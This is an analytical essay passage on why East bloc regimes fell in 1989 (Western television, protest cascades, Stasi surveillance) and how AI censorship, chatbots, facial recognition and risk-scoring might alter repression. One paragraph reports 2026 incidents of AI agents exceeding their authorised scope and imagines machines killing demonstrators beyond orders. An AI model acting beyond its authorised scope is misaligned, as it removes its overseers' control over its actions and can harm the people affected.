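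The machines would also have to accept their orders as valid. A system trained to obey the law might refuse to fire on peaceful marchers. In East Germany it might have objected to any use of the army at home, since the constitution gave the army the task of defending the country against outside attack. But a ruling party that controls parliament and the courts can change the law, or produce a justification that the system accepts. Forethought worries that military leaders could use AI to write such justifications. Legal limits are most useful where someone independent of the ruler can enforce them, and the bloc's governments had removed most such people.

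A valid order can still be a mistake. If Berlin's gates had been automated in November 1989, they might have held the crowd back until an official released them. They might also have opened at once, all along the Wall, if somebody had entered Schabowski's "immediately" into the system. Jäger's confusion at least delayed the consequences of his superiors' mistake for several hours. In Leipzig, a system that followed Honecker's instruction literally would have attacked the march at its start. A system designed to ask for confirmation when conditions changed would have waited for Krenz to call back.

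Romania also raises the question of whose orders such machines would obey. If the army's machines had taken orders from the defence minister, Milea could have stopped them in Timișoara as he stopped his men. Machines that obeyed only Ceaușescu might have gone on fighting after he fled Bucharest. They would have protected him against his generals, but his opponents would have needed to capture, deceive or kill only him. A ruler who wanted the system to survive him would have to let someone else command it, and that person might use it against him.

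Even a clear order from the right person would not guarantee that an AI system obeyed. In 2026 leading AI developers disclosed several incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, exceeded their authorised scope. Exceeding an order could be just as dangerous to a ruler as refusing it. Roberts notes that the violence in Prague and Timișoara generally made things worse for those who used it, so a machine that killed demonstrators when its commander wanted them contained might start a revolt.

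Machines could be useful to a dictator without being perfect, since human enforcers were unreliable too. He could reasonably prefer a system that malfunctioned once a year to an army that might desert him once a decade. Which is safer depends on how much damage each failure does and whether he can correct it. He could tolerate a malfunction that lost him one street, but one that disabled every unit, or put them under someone else's command, could end his rule as quickly as the Romanian army ended Ceaușescu's.

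With the technology of 2026, AI gives enforcers fewer chances to refuse orders by helping police act before they need large numbers of men, but once a crowd is in the street, the regime still depends on men who can refuse. If machines replaced enough enforcers to control crowds without human help, refusal by ordinary soldiers and policemen would no longer threaten the regime. It would instead be vulnerable to refusal by the commanders, technicians and developers who controlled the machines, and to faults in the machines.

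## News from the West and from neighbouring states

The client governments owned the press and the broadcasters, but they could not stop information leakage, meaning news that reached citizens although their rulers wanted to keep it from them. Such news can show people that life is better elsewhere, which gives them a grievance. It can show that protest is possible, because others have protested and escaped punishment, or even won. It can also tell people where and when others are protesting, so that they can join in. A West German film set in a well-stocked kitchen might have only the first of these effects.

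Some news of protest spreads with a regime's approval rather than despite its censorship. In June 1989 East Germany's parliament publicly endorsed the killings in Beijing, and the country's leaders had good reason to want citizens to hear about the killings.

East Germany offers the best evidence on leakage because most of its people could watch West German television in their own language and some could not. The conventional view, found in an essay from Harvard's Shorenstein Center (2012), is that Western television was a source of truth for decades and gave critical support to the opposition in 1989. In the foreword to ICNC's *Freedom over the Airwaves* (2015), Roberts makes a similar claim about Western broadcasts to Poland and Czechoslovakia, and he regards the people who helped end communist rule as the best witnesses. They can describe what they heard and watched, but they are less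 reliable on what they would have done without it.

### The valley of the clueless

Hills and distance kept West German television out of most of the Dresden district in the south-east, which East Germans called the "valley of the clueless". *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) used this difference in reception to test whether foreign television weakened support for the regime. The data came from a survey by East Germany's Central Institute for Youth Research, conducted between November 1988 and February 1989. The 3,564 respondents, whose average age was 23, came from eight districts. They filled in unmarked questionnaires and dropped them into a sealed urn. In the Dresden district, 64 percent of respondents never watched West German television, compared with 2 percent in the other seven districts.

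Simply comparing viewers with non-viewers would be misleading, since people who already disliked the regime may have been keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller compared places instead. Few East Germans could have moved house for better reception, because on average they crossed a county boundary once in a lifetime. In its simplest form, their estimate is:

effect of watching = (average support outside Dresden − average support in Dresden) ÷ (share watching outside Dresden − share watching in Dresden)

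Suppose support is 0.1 points higher outside Dresden and the share of viewers is 62 percentage points higher. If television explains the whole gap, the extra 62 viewers in every hundred people account for it, so watching raised their support by 0.1 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.16 points each. This calculation works only if nothing else about living in Dresden affected people's politics.

Kern and Hainmueller found that watching West German television raised support for the East German regime, whereas the conventional view predicts that it would lower it. After they adjusted for age, sex and parents' occupations, the increase was between 0.19 and 0.26 points on a four-point scale, which they describe as 11 to 15 percent. Viewers felt closer to East Germany, were more convinced of Marxism-Leninism and were more likely to think that the state used its power in line with their views.

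The most likely reason is that viewers watched for fun. Access to Western television raised satisfaction with leisure by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. There was weaker evidence that it also put viewers off West Germany, perhaps by showing unemployment and crime there.

Applications to emigrate followed a similar pattern. Within the Dresden district, counties without reception had 6.03 new applications per thousand residents a year between 1985 and 1988, and counties with full or partial reception had 2.82. In 1988 the Dresden district had the highest rate of the eight districts. But East Berlin, where reception was excellent, came second, so television was not the only influence.

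Some East German officials had noticed the same effect. When residents of the town of Weissenberg put up an illegal satellite dish, the mayor and local party officials begged the authorities to let them keep it. They reported that people had become more positive about the state and had withdrawn all their applications to leave. The officials might have said this even if it was untrue, because they would have had to live among angry viewers if the dish were removed. In August 1988 the Politburo legalised almost all private dishes.

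Only one of the eight districts in the comparison, Dresden, lacked the signal, so anything else unusual about it could have produced the result. Kern and Hainmueller found nothing unusual in its housing, pollution, consumer spending or vote in the 1946 elections. They also got a similar result from a 1984 survey when they replaced Dresden with Greifswald, a northern town with poor reception. These checks answer the objection fairly well. A harder problem is that the main survey covered young people in a quiet winter, when hardly anyone expected the regime to fall. Television that kept them content in January might have had a different effect in October, when it was reporting on events in their own towns.

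### Television and the spread of protest

Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern (2015), in *A spatial analysis of the impact of West German television on protest*, compared the strength of the Western television signal in each East German county with 2,734 protest events during the revolution, between September 1989 and March 1990. They calculated signal strength from the terrain and the position of the transmitters, and drew the protest events largely from police and Stasi records. After allowing for more than twenty other differences between counties, they found no sign that access to Western television made protest more likely (*How did West German TV affect East German protests?*, Good Authority, 2015). The result was the same when they looked only at each county's first protest, and when they let the effect differ before and after the opening of the Wall.

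Kern had reached the same conclusion in an earlier article, summarised in The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011). The pattern does not seem limited to 1989. In *Mass Media and the Diffusion of Collective Action in Authoritarian Regimes*, Crabtree, Kern and Pfaff examined the East German uprising of June 1953, which people on both sides of the Iron Curtain blamed on an American radio station in Berlin. They found no evidence that its broadcasts had spread the revolt, and thought that personal ties probably had.

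Those ties complicate any comparison of counties. Suppose a woman in Dresden cannot get Western television but has five friends and relatives elsewhere who can. If each has a 30 percent chance of telling her about a protest they saw on the news, she has an 83 percent chance of hearing about it. Her county will then behave much like theirs, and a researcher will find little effect of television even if everyone's information came from it. Crabtree and his co-authors allowed for protest spreading from one county to the next, but news carried by telephone or train can skip several counties.

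Grdešić (2014), in *Television and protest in East Germany's revolution, 1989-1990*, followed the whole country over time, an approach that can detect an effect that reaches everybody. He found that West German coverage of protests was associated with an increase in protest during the first phase of the revolution, and that East German television reacted to what the West German channels showed. However, a growing movement attracts both cameras and new marchers, so coverage could come before larger protests without causing them.

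Western television may have done more damage by exposing the regime's lies. Gläßel and Paula (2019), in *Sometimes Less Is More*, matched 17,551 ratings of East German state media, taken from weekly surveys, with the daily content of West German news. When the state's news blatantly censored the events of 1989, people who could see the Western version turned against the state's news. A government that loses its audience this way can no longer calm people or tell them its side. This finding is compatible with *Opium for the Masses*, because the same aerial brought in the quiz shows and the evening news, and the news mattered more in a crisis.

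Direct contact with Westerners may have had a stronger political effect than watching them on television, partly because visitors could answer questions and were harder to treat as light entertainment. In 1972 East Germany agreed to make visits by West Germans easier, but it restricted them more in some districts than in others. *The Effects of Across-Regime Interpersonal Contact on the Support for Authoritarian Regimes* (Stegmann 2018) compares places near the boundaries between these districts. Those with fewer restrictions received more Western visitors and had more protest.

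These studies make it hard to believe that pictures of Western prosperity brought the regime down. They are weaker evidence against a role for news of protest, because that news could easily travel by other means. In Leipzig, people who wanted to join the marches hardly needed a broadcaster to learn the time and place, since the marches happened every Monday in the city centre.

### Reform news from inside the bloc

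Most East Germans had been able to watch Western television since the 1960s, and the regime had tolerated it. In the late 1980s the news itself changed, and much of it now came from other communist countries. Gorbachev's speeches were official Soviet statements. The Polish government announced its own election defeat. Hungarian state television showed the reburial of Imre Nagy live, and Kramer puts the crowd in Budapest in the hundreds of thousands.

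News from Poland and Hungary was more useful to a potential East German protester than news about life in West Germany. East Germans already knew that West Germans were richer, but they did not know what Moscow would tolerate. The Soviet leadership kept its decision against intervention secret, so foreign journalists could not report it. The best evidence was what happened to Poles and Hungarians who tested the limits.

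East Germany's leaders understood the danger, and on 18 November 1988 they stopped the distribution of *Sputnik*, a monthly digest of the Soviet press. Its editors had begun to print criticism of Stalin and articles on the Soviet pact with Nazi Germany (Kleinhardt 2016, *»Sputnik« magazine as a journalistic ambassador of the USSR*). The authorities also withdrew five Soviet films that cinemas had been about to show, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Glasnost passing East Germany by*.

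Twelve days after the ban, the Stasi sent the leadership a summary of the public reaction, reproduced in Stasi-Mediathek's *Hinweise zu einigen bedeutsamen Aspekten der Reaktion der Bevölkerung*. Its officers found massive criticism in every district, well beyond the magazine's readership, and hardly any difference between party members and everyone else. People mainly complained that the government was treating them as politically immature. Even the minority who supported the ban thought the party had handled it badly, by offering no explanation at first and letting Western broadcasters supply one.

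The ban on the Soviet magazine *Sputnik* could offend even East Germans who had never read it. "The forbidden fruit always tastes better," one young man told the news agency. The party had praised friendship with the Soviet Union for decades, so it could not dismiss a Soviet magazine as enemy propaganda without embarrassing its own members. Moscow did nothing about the ban. Soviet officials in East Berlin privately thought it stupid but did not want to quarrel with an important ally. A year later, with Honecker gone, the magazine was back on sale, along with a special issue containing the articles he had banned.

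Western television also carried news from within the bloc. On 9 October two East Germans secretly filmed the Leipzig march from a church tower and had the tape smuggled to West Berlin, and West German television showed it to the rest of East Germany the next evening. Bösch, in *Medien als Katalysatoren der Wende?*, finds a strong media influence in both East Germany and Poland, but in Poland it came initially from the underground press.

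News from inside the bloc probably mattered more than news about the West, because it was newer and people could learn more from it about the risks of protesting. But nobody has measured its effect as carefully as that of Western television. There was no region where people didn't hear that Solidarity had won, so researchers have no comparison group.

### What AI adds to censorship

Honecker's censors could control what East German editors printed, but not the West German broadcasts that East Germans received at home. Most news now travels over networks that a government can inspect, and AI makes the inspection much cheaper. Older filters searched for forbidden words, which people learned to avoid, but a language model can recognise a hint or a joke. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked Chinese database of some 133,000 examples that somebody had assembled for a language model to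 sort by political sensitivity. One example was a story about losing power that used the old saying that monkeys scatter when the tree falls. The leak showed what the system's operators wanted to catch, but not how often the system caught it.

A filter can stop a message from spreading without catching every copy. Suppose everyone who reads a message sends it to three other people. If the filter deletes 60 percent of the copies, each reader still produces 1.2 new readers on average, and the message spreads. If it deletes 70 percent, each produces 0.9, and the message eventually dies out. A modest improvement near that threshold could therefore confine a rumour to one town when it would otherwise have reached the whole country, though it would not stop people from passing the rumour on in conversation.

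With chatbots, a government can shape the answers people get as well as block their sources. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more errors. DeepSeek's model refused about a third of the questions, while OpenAI's refused very few. The tested models are older than those now in use. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, though the center is not a neutral judge of Chinese products.

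When an AI model refuses to answer, users can infer that there is something to hide, as East German readers could when *Sputnik* went missing. It is harder to notice when a fluent answer leaves out the important part. A government with today's AI could have distributed an East German edition with the Stalin articles rewritten instead of banning the magazine. But readers who found the original would have had proof of the forgery, and the results in *Sometimes Less Is More* suggest how they would have reacted.

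Tailoring political arguments to each citizen has so far added little to their persuasive effect. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point to their effect. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to half, mainly because it then made more factual claims. More of those claims were also false. A dictatorship could use such models on an enormous scale. Its citizens might be easier to persuade than the British participants if they had nothing to check the claims against, or much harder if they had learned to distrust everything official.

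The East German evidence suggests that entertainment may be more useful to a dictator than argument. Honecker could not let people watch West German films and quiz shows without also letting in the news. A government that could generate endless entertainment, or translate foreign programmes and cut out the politics, would no longer have to let in the news.

### Tools on the other side

AI also helps people find out what their governments want to hide, perhaps most importantly through translation. Language barriers helped keep the Soviet bloc's populations apart, and rulers can no longer count on them. East Germans near the Polish and Czechoslovak borders could have picked up their neighbours' television, but Kern and Hainmueller ignored this because few would have understood it. With a translation program, a family in Görlitz could have followed the Polish election campaign on Polish television.

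Other tools get round the filter itself. Virtual private networks disguise users' traffic so that they can reach blocked sites. Anyone can download some language models and run them on a good laptop without an internet connection, so a smuggled memory stick can now hold a model that answers questions about history in any major language. Outsiders can also alter such models. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

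People must also want to use these tools. Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). Access alone had almost no effect on how much political news the students read. Like East German viewers, they mostly used the open channel for something other than politics. Students whom the researchers also encouraged to visit foreign news sites for a while kept reading them afterwards and became more critical of the government. A sudden crisis or a clumsy ban can also create interest in political news. Rulers therefore do best with a filter that most people never notice, but such a filter is hardest to maintain when everyone is looking for news.

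### When the patron is the source

All these methods work only if the people who run the filter want to stop the news. In 1988 the most unsettling news in East Germany came from Moscow. If each client government had run its own AI filter, Honecker could have removed Gorbachev's speeches from every screen in the country, but his own party members would have been as angry as they were over *Sputnik*. If Moscow had run one system for the whole bloc, Honecker could not have removed the speeches, and every East German who asked the official chatbot about reform would have received the Soviet leadership's latest views on it.

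A shared system would have served a hard-line Soviet leader much better. He could have kept Polish election results out of East Germany and Hungarian border news out of Czechoslovakia, which no client government could do reliably alone. So AI makes this kind of failure less likely, whether the news comes from the West or from neighbouring states, as long as the patron and its clients want to hide the same things. The risk remains if the patron changes its mind. A patron that controlled what the whole sphere read could then spread news of its own reforms faster than any foreign broadcaster, and its clients could not answer it.

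## Hidden discontent and the limits of surveillance

Rulers who control the news still have to find out what their subjects think, and people who fear their rulers have good reason to hide it. In 1989 the size and speed of the protests surprised governments, dissidents and most of the people who marched. A German polling institute asked East Germans about this in early 1990 for *Now out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran's attempt to explain the surprise. About three in four said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise. The real share was probably higher, because people tend to believe afterwards that they had expected an event when they hadn't.

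### Private opinions and public ones

Kuran set out his theory in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), a few months before the bloc fell, using the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions as examples. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. In spring 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who later replaced him, told close associates that the Shah would survive. Kuran attributes such errors to preference falsification, his term for misrepresenting one's private views in public under social or political pressure.

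In his model, a person choosing which side to support in public weighs her reputation against the discomfort of pretending. She knows that she cannot change the outcome alone, so it does not enter her decision. Let *x* be her private opinion, from 0 (content with the regime) to 1 (wholly opposed), and *S* the share of the population she expects to side with the opposition. She sides with it herself when

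*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

Here *F* is the social reward for supporting the opposition, and *f* is the reward for supporting the government. Each reward grows with support for that side. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest.

Suppose each side's reward is 10 times its share of support, and being completely honest about one's views is worth 6. A woman who wholly opposes the regime and expects to protest alone gets 6 from protesting and 10 from keeping quiet, so she keeps quiet. She will speak out only once she expects more than a fifth of the population to do the same. A country where everyone was like her could therefore look completely loyal.

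In a protest cascade, each person who joins makes it safer or more sensible for others to join. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) described such processes by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must take part before she does. In a riot, people have thresholds partly because the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows.

In a group of ten people with thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the first protests alone because everyone else is waiting for at least two others. If one of the thresholds of 2 falls to 1, that person joins the first, the two of them bring in the other person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten are protesting. The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5, so even an opinion poll that people answered honestly would barely show the change. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) makes the general point that, in these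 models, tiny differences in thresholds can decide whether everyone acts or almost nobody does.

Kuran also proposes a measure of a country's revolutionary potential. He defines it as the share of the population that a cascade would add to the opposition, minus the jump in expectations needed to start the cascade. Countries that look equally calm can have very different scores. The score is 0 if no cascade is possible. It is 0.3 if people would have to expect 50 percent to join and the cascade would then stop at 80 percent. It is 0.8 if an expectation of 20 percent would be enough to bring in everyone.

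Growing discontent can raise this potential, but in the model it cannot start a revolution by itself. Something must also change what people expect of one another, or the rewards and punishments they face. This fits Kramer's view that Soviet policy had changed by 1989 while popular opposition was no deeper than before. Once people began to doubt that Soviet tanks would come, almost everyone's threshold could fall at the same time.

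Some of the discontent was recent, however, and officials could see some of it because communist governments ran secret opinion polls. Czechoslovakia's bulletin of results, which *Now out of Never* cites, was marked "not meant for the public, which means not even for your friends and acquaintances". In East Germany, confidential surveys by the Central Institute for Youth Research recorded a steep fall in young people's attachment to the state in the late 1980s. Some of the people who marched in October 1989 had therefore changed their minds fairly recently, rather than pretending for decades.

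### Crowds as evidence

In Kuran's account, citizens know what they think of the regime but not what others will do. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann adds in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (1994) that people are also unsure how bad the regime is, because each knows mainly her own experience of it. They learn from a large demonstration that many others have had bad experiences too.

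Suppose a cautious citizen thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the regime is rotten throughout. She puts the chance of a big march at 80 percent if it is rotten and 20 percent if it is not. When she sees a big march, her estimate of the chance that the regime is rotten rises to 63 percent (0.24 ÷ 0.38), and she may decide to march next week. In Lohmann's account, turnout changes opinion when it differs from what people expected, so a large crowd can count as a failure if people expected a larger one. Moderates also matter more than radicals, whose presence reveals little because everyone knows they will march whatever happens.

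The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig gave a new public signal of discontent each week. Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* reports about 1,200 people outside St Nicholas's Church on 4 September. By 2 October there were up to 20,000 marchers, and a week later more than 70,000. In *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, Lohmann (1997) counts thirteen consecutive Monday demonstrations from 25 September to 18 December, the largest of which drew more than 300,000 people on 6 November, in a city of roughly half a million. Her earlier article covers 42 Monday demonstrations in five cycles up to 1991.

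The growth in turnout fits both theories, because a larger crowd made marching safer and also revealed more about the regime. A theory based only on fear does not predict the decline after 6 November, because marching was by then safer than it had ever been. Lohmann argues that turnout fell because people had learned what they could from the marches. But they had also got much of what they wanted when the Wall opened three days after the peak, and turnout figures cannot separate these two explanations.

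Personal accounts give some support to the idea that crowds reduce fear. In *Who were 'the people'?*, Dale quotes a Leipzig marcher who walked into the crowd alone, saw the police and felt no fear. Well before 1989, others had learned what their neighbours thought. Uwe Schwabe, later a historian at a Leipzig museum, told The Wilson Quarterly for *Before the Fall* that he first heard young people talk freely about politics at the church's Monday meetings in 1984, when he was 22. The churches gave a few hundred people a realistic idea of their own numbers, which the rest of the country lacked.

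### What critics say of the two accounts

The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp thinks both kinds of theory should pay more attention to what individual protesters believed. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (1995), which he wrote with Peter Voss and Christiane Gern, draws on a survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents from November and December 1990 and interviews with 209 members of opposition groups. Many said their own participation had made a difference. Since one person in a crowd of 70,000 can hardly matter, Opp concluded that people had marched because they overestimated their influence.

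Lohmann objects that the respondents already knew they had won, and might have answered quite differently after a defeat. She also shows that nobody needs to overestimate anything for a revolt to happen. In her example, ten people each decide whether to join a revolt that succeeds if at least three take part. Success is worth 1 to everyone, and joining costs each person a private amount between 0 and 1. Each joins only if her cost is lower than the chance that her participation will decide the result. Three sets of expectations turn out to be self-confirming:

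| What each person expects of the others | Chance that a given person joins | Chance that the revolt succeeds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody will join | 0% | 0% |
| Very few will join | 3.6% | About 0.5% |
| A fair number will join | 28% | About 57% |

Every row has the same range of costs, and only people's expectations of one another differ. A secret police force that knew how everyone felt about the regime and how much each person feared arrest would still need to know what people expected of their neighbours.

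In his reply, Opp objected that Lohmann's model had unrealistic assumptions and no empirical input, whereas survey researchers had at least asked the people concerned. The model proves that people could have revolted without exaggerating their influence, but not that they did. Memories collected a year after a victory are also poor evidence of what people believed beforehand, although little better is available.

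A more general weakness of threshold theories is that nobody can observe a person's threshold before that person acts. Macy and Evtushenko note that researchers have applied such models or related ideas to booing audiences, failed share offerings, school shootings and the Arab Spring, among other subjects. An idea that fits so many events after they happen is hard to refute. Kuran's prediction that revolutions will keep surprising people is testable in principle, but it gives a government no warning of any particular one.

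These models can also make it seem that the first protesters appeared by chance. The Nation's *History Didn’t Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* stresses years of organising and the example of movements in Poland and Hungary, but *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* finds that no group organised the gathering of 9 October. They can both be right, because activists had kept the Monday meetings going for years, so 70,000 people knew where to go without an invitation. A study reported in Berliner Zeitung (2025) traces the spread of the protests from Leipzig to the remotest parts of the country and credits pastors with a leading role.

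### Why the Stasi did not prevent it

The Stasi had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 and about 180,000 informers, together roughly one person in sixty. It knew the organised opposition in detail. In a report of 1 June 1989, which the historians Armin Mitter and Stefan Wolle published the next year, it counted about 160 groups with some 2,500 members, including a hard core of about 60. Informers also helped to lead the new parties. Wolfgang Schnur, a founder of Democratic Awakening, and Ibrahim Böhme, a founder of the new Social Democratic Party, had worked for the Stasi for years.

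The Stasi had therefore found most of the people with thresholds near zero. The hundreds of thousands who followed them had given it little reason to open a file. Kopstein argues in *Workers' resistance and the demise of East Germany* that historians have made too much of dissident intellectuals, whom the security services controlled and infiltrated. Workers resisted more persistently, in everyday ways, but outside Poland they rarely expressed their demands politically. An informer in a factory could report that workers were grumbling about wages, but not whether they would march, because the workers themselves did not know.

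The Stasi sometimes told East Germany's leaders things they did not want to hear. In 1988 it reported that the ban on *Sputnik* had angered party members as much as everyone else, and in the summer of 1989 it described widespread frustration with shortages and travel restrictions. At a meeting on 31 August, Mielke asked his regional commanders whether an uprising like that of 17 June 1953 was about to break out. An officer from Gera assured him that it was not. The Leipzig commander admitted that the mood was bad but said the Stasi had matters firmly in hand. Both answers may have been reasonable at the time, because nothing visible has to happen in a country close to a cascade until someone starts it.

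The leaders made poor use of the reports they received. Honecker told interviewers after his fall that he had paid them little attention because they contained what he could have learned from the Western media. He was partly right, which makes his inaction harder to excuse. People complained about travel, shortages and the party's refusal to reform, and the Stasi could not solve these problems by recruiting more informers.

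By the end of 1988, the Stasi had also registered about 86,000 people for action in a national emergency. It planned to arrest some 3,000 at once, intern nearly 11,000 and watch most of the rest, but nobody gave the order in 1989. The authorities had already tried removing individual dissidents. In early 1988, after a protest in Berlin, they pushed the painter Bärbel Bohley and others out of the country. Bohley came back that August and a year later helped to found New Forum, the largest of the new opposition groups.

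The sociologist Steven Pfaff argued in *The Limits of Coercive Surveillance* (2001) that such a system could secure outward conformity but not loyalty. People learned to behave correctly in public and shared their real opinions only with small circles of family and friends. As long as everyone expected the state to punish dissent, the system looked stable. When that expectation weakened, the state had few committed supporters to rely on. Pfaff's argument is close to Kuran's, but Pfaff holds surveillance itself partly responsible for the lack of real support.

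Surveillance also did lasting damage to trust. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), the economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighbouring counties on either side of Stasi district boundaries, where living conditions were similar but one district office had recruited more informers than the other. Decades later, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted one another and public institutions less, earned less and were more often unemployed.

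Their study measures the harm that earlier spying caused after reunification, so it does not show whether spying had delayed a revolt. It may well have, because people who distrust their neighbours find it harder to organise and to discover how many others agree with them. In the simulation in *Wenn Du gehst, geh ich auch!*, societies consistently underestimate the potential for political change when their members move around less. If spying keeps people apart in a similar way, it can prevent protest for years and leave everyone, including the spies, more surprised when people do protest.

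### Facial recognition and unrest in China

With facial-recognition cameras, a government can track almost everyone in a city, whereas the Stasi's informers could follow only a few thousand people closely. The best evidence on whether this prevents protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines 9,267 reports of political unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of facial-recognition AI purchases by police and other security agencies, drawn from nearly three million government procurement contracts.

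Beraja and colleagues first asked whether unrest led local authorities to buy AI security technology. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread), security purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. But a third factor, such as a local boom, might have caused both, so the researchers used weather to isolate the effect of unrest. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular town protest too, but it is unlikely to affect AI purchases three months later except through the unrest. When they used only the variation in unrest that weather could predict, the estimate rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

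Police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less of it would not show whether the technology worked. The study instead tested whether weather that usually encourages unrest had a smaller effect where the police had already accumulated more AI, and found that it did. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. Police forces with more facial recognition also hired fewer new staff afterwards and moved towards skilled desk jobs, so the technology seems to have replaced some of the enforcers on whom a regime would otherwise depend.

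The purchases also strengthened the industry. Within two years of a first contract from a security agency in a place with recent unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 percent, many of them for commercial customers. Such firms became about three times as likely to start exporting. A ruler who buys these systems to control his own population may therefore have better ones to sell to other governments, including his client states.

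SCCEI's *Autocracy and AI Innovation*, a Stanford summary of the research, states without qualification that the purchases suppressed local unrest. It gets the direction of the effect right, but only 0.6 of the 2.4 events recorded in the average prefecture each quarter were protests. The rest were public demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott. The counts came from news reports, and police who are better at preventing protests may also be better at preventing reports of them. Beraja and colleagues respond that Chinese censors have generally not targeted local unrest, and that Radio Free Asia's figures are similar. They do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

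Their data end two years before the largest recent test of surveillance in China. In November 2022, people in several cities protested against the country's severe Covid restrictions, many holding up blank sheets of paper. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, point out that a surveillance system designed to identify individuals struggled with a crowd that shared a frustration. The government lifted most of the restrictions within weeks, while police tracked down and detained some of the participants. Facial recognition may be good at stopping the small protests that could start a cascade, and at punishing people afterwards, but much less useful while a large protest is under way.

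In Iran, the government installed AI-equipped cameras to detect women without headscarves, but many women kept defying the rule. In January 2026, millions protested in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the regime survived by shooting demonstrators, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The cameras did not prevent the cascade, and the regime still needed men willing to fire, as a regime would have in 1989.

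Language models extend surveillance from faces to what people write. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) observes that working surveillance systems already use abilities that ordinary chatbots have, such as classifying texts, picking out names and mapping social networks. Russia's Oculus system, for example, searches online text for banned material and monitors the people who share it. The Stasi could never read every letter or listen to every telephone call, but a model can read every message in a country. No study like *AI-tocracy* has yet shown how much protest a government prevents by reading people's messages.

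### False alarms

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that any system that scores people for risk forces a dictator to make a trade-off, however much the technology improves. The police need a cut-off score above which they act. If it is low, they harass many harmless people, who may turn against the regime, and if it is high, they miss real opponents.

Because opponents are rare, even a good detector will mostly flag other people. Suppose a country has 10 million adults, of whom 10,000 are organising opposition. A detector identifies 90 percent of the organisers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 9,000 organisers and 99,900 other people, so only about one in twelve of the people it flags is an organiser. It will also miss the other 1,000 organisers. The table compares this detector with some invented alternatives.

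| Detector | Organisers flagged | Others flagged | Organisers as a share of the list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Finds 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
| Lower cut-off: finds 97%, wrongly flags 5% | 9,700 | 499,500 | 2% |
| Higher cut-off: finds 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 6,000 | 9,990 | 38% |
| Two independent checks, each finding 90% and wrongly flagging 1% | 8,100 | 999 | 89% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian correctly conclude that a perfect police state is mathematically impossible, but the last row shows how much a second check could improve an imperfect one. The first detector narrows 10 million people to about 109,000, whom the police can then examine more closely. A list of this length would not have overwhelmed the Stasi, which had 91,000 full-time staff and an emergency list of 86,000 people.

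The second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Someone who runs a large choir messages a hundred people and books halls at short notice, so they may look like an organiser to any system that studies contacts. If the second check cleared only half of the people whom the first had wrongly flagged, 8,100 organisers would share the list with 49,950 others, and about one person in seven would be an organiser. Human investigators could do better, but they are slower, and a government that relies on them loses much of the speed it bought the system for.

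A dictator may also care less about false alarms than a democratic government would. How much false alarms hurt him depends on what the police do to the people on the list. If the police secretly read 99,900 innocent people's messages, few will ever know, but if they arrest those people, their relatives and friends will learn that obedience did not protect them. China's pandemic health codes, which gave each citizen a colour that determined where they could go, caused this kind of resentment when the system quarantined people by mistake. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings.

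Surveillance also becomes less reliable over time, for two reasons. Opponents learn what the system looks for and change their behaviour, so a detector trained on last year's organisers gets worse at finding this year's. Local officials also distort their reports, hiding unrest from superiors who want calm and inventing threats for those who want vigilance. As with false production figures, AI can expose this only if the leadership wants to know. Honecker ignored reports that were broadly accurate.

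### When discontent is general

Finding the organisers helps a regime most when a protest depends on them. In the ten-person example with the lowered threshold, arresting any one person limits the protest, because each step needs everyone who came before. But suppose discontent is widespread and the thresholds are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. The police can arrest any one of the ten and the other nine will still march. To prevent the protest, they would have to arrest both people with a threshold of 0, or several of those who would come next.

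Knowing whom to arrest clearly helped Poland's communist party a great deal in December 1981. Martial law began with the internment of thousands of Solidarity activists, and the party held power for more than seven years afterwards, although most Poles' opinions had presumably not changed. In Leipzig in October 1989, by contrast, the police could have arrested every known dissident in the city and still have faced tens of thousands of marchers. They had arrested dozens of people outside the church on 11 September, but more people came in the following weeks.

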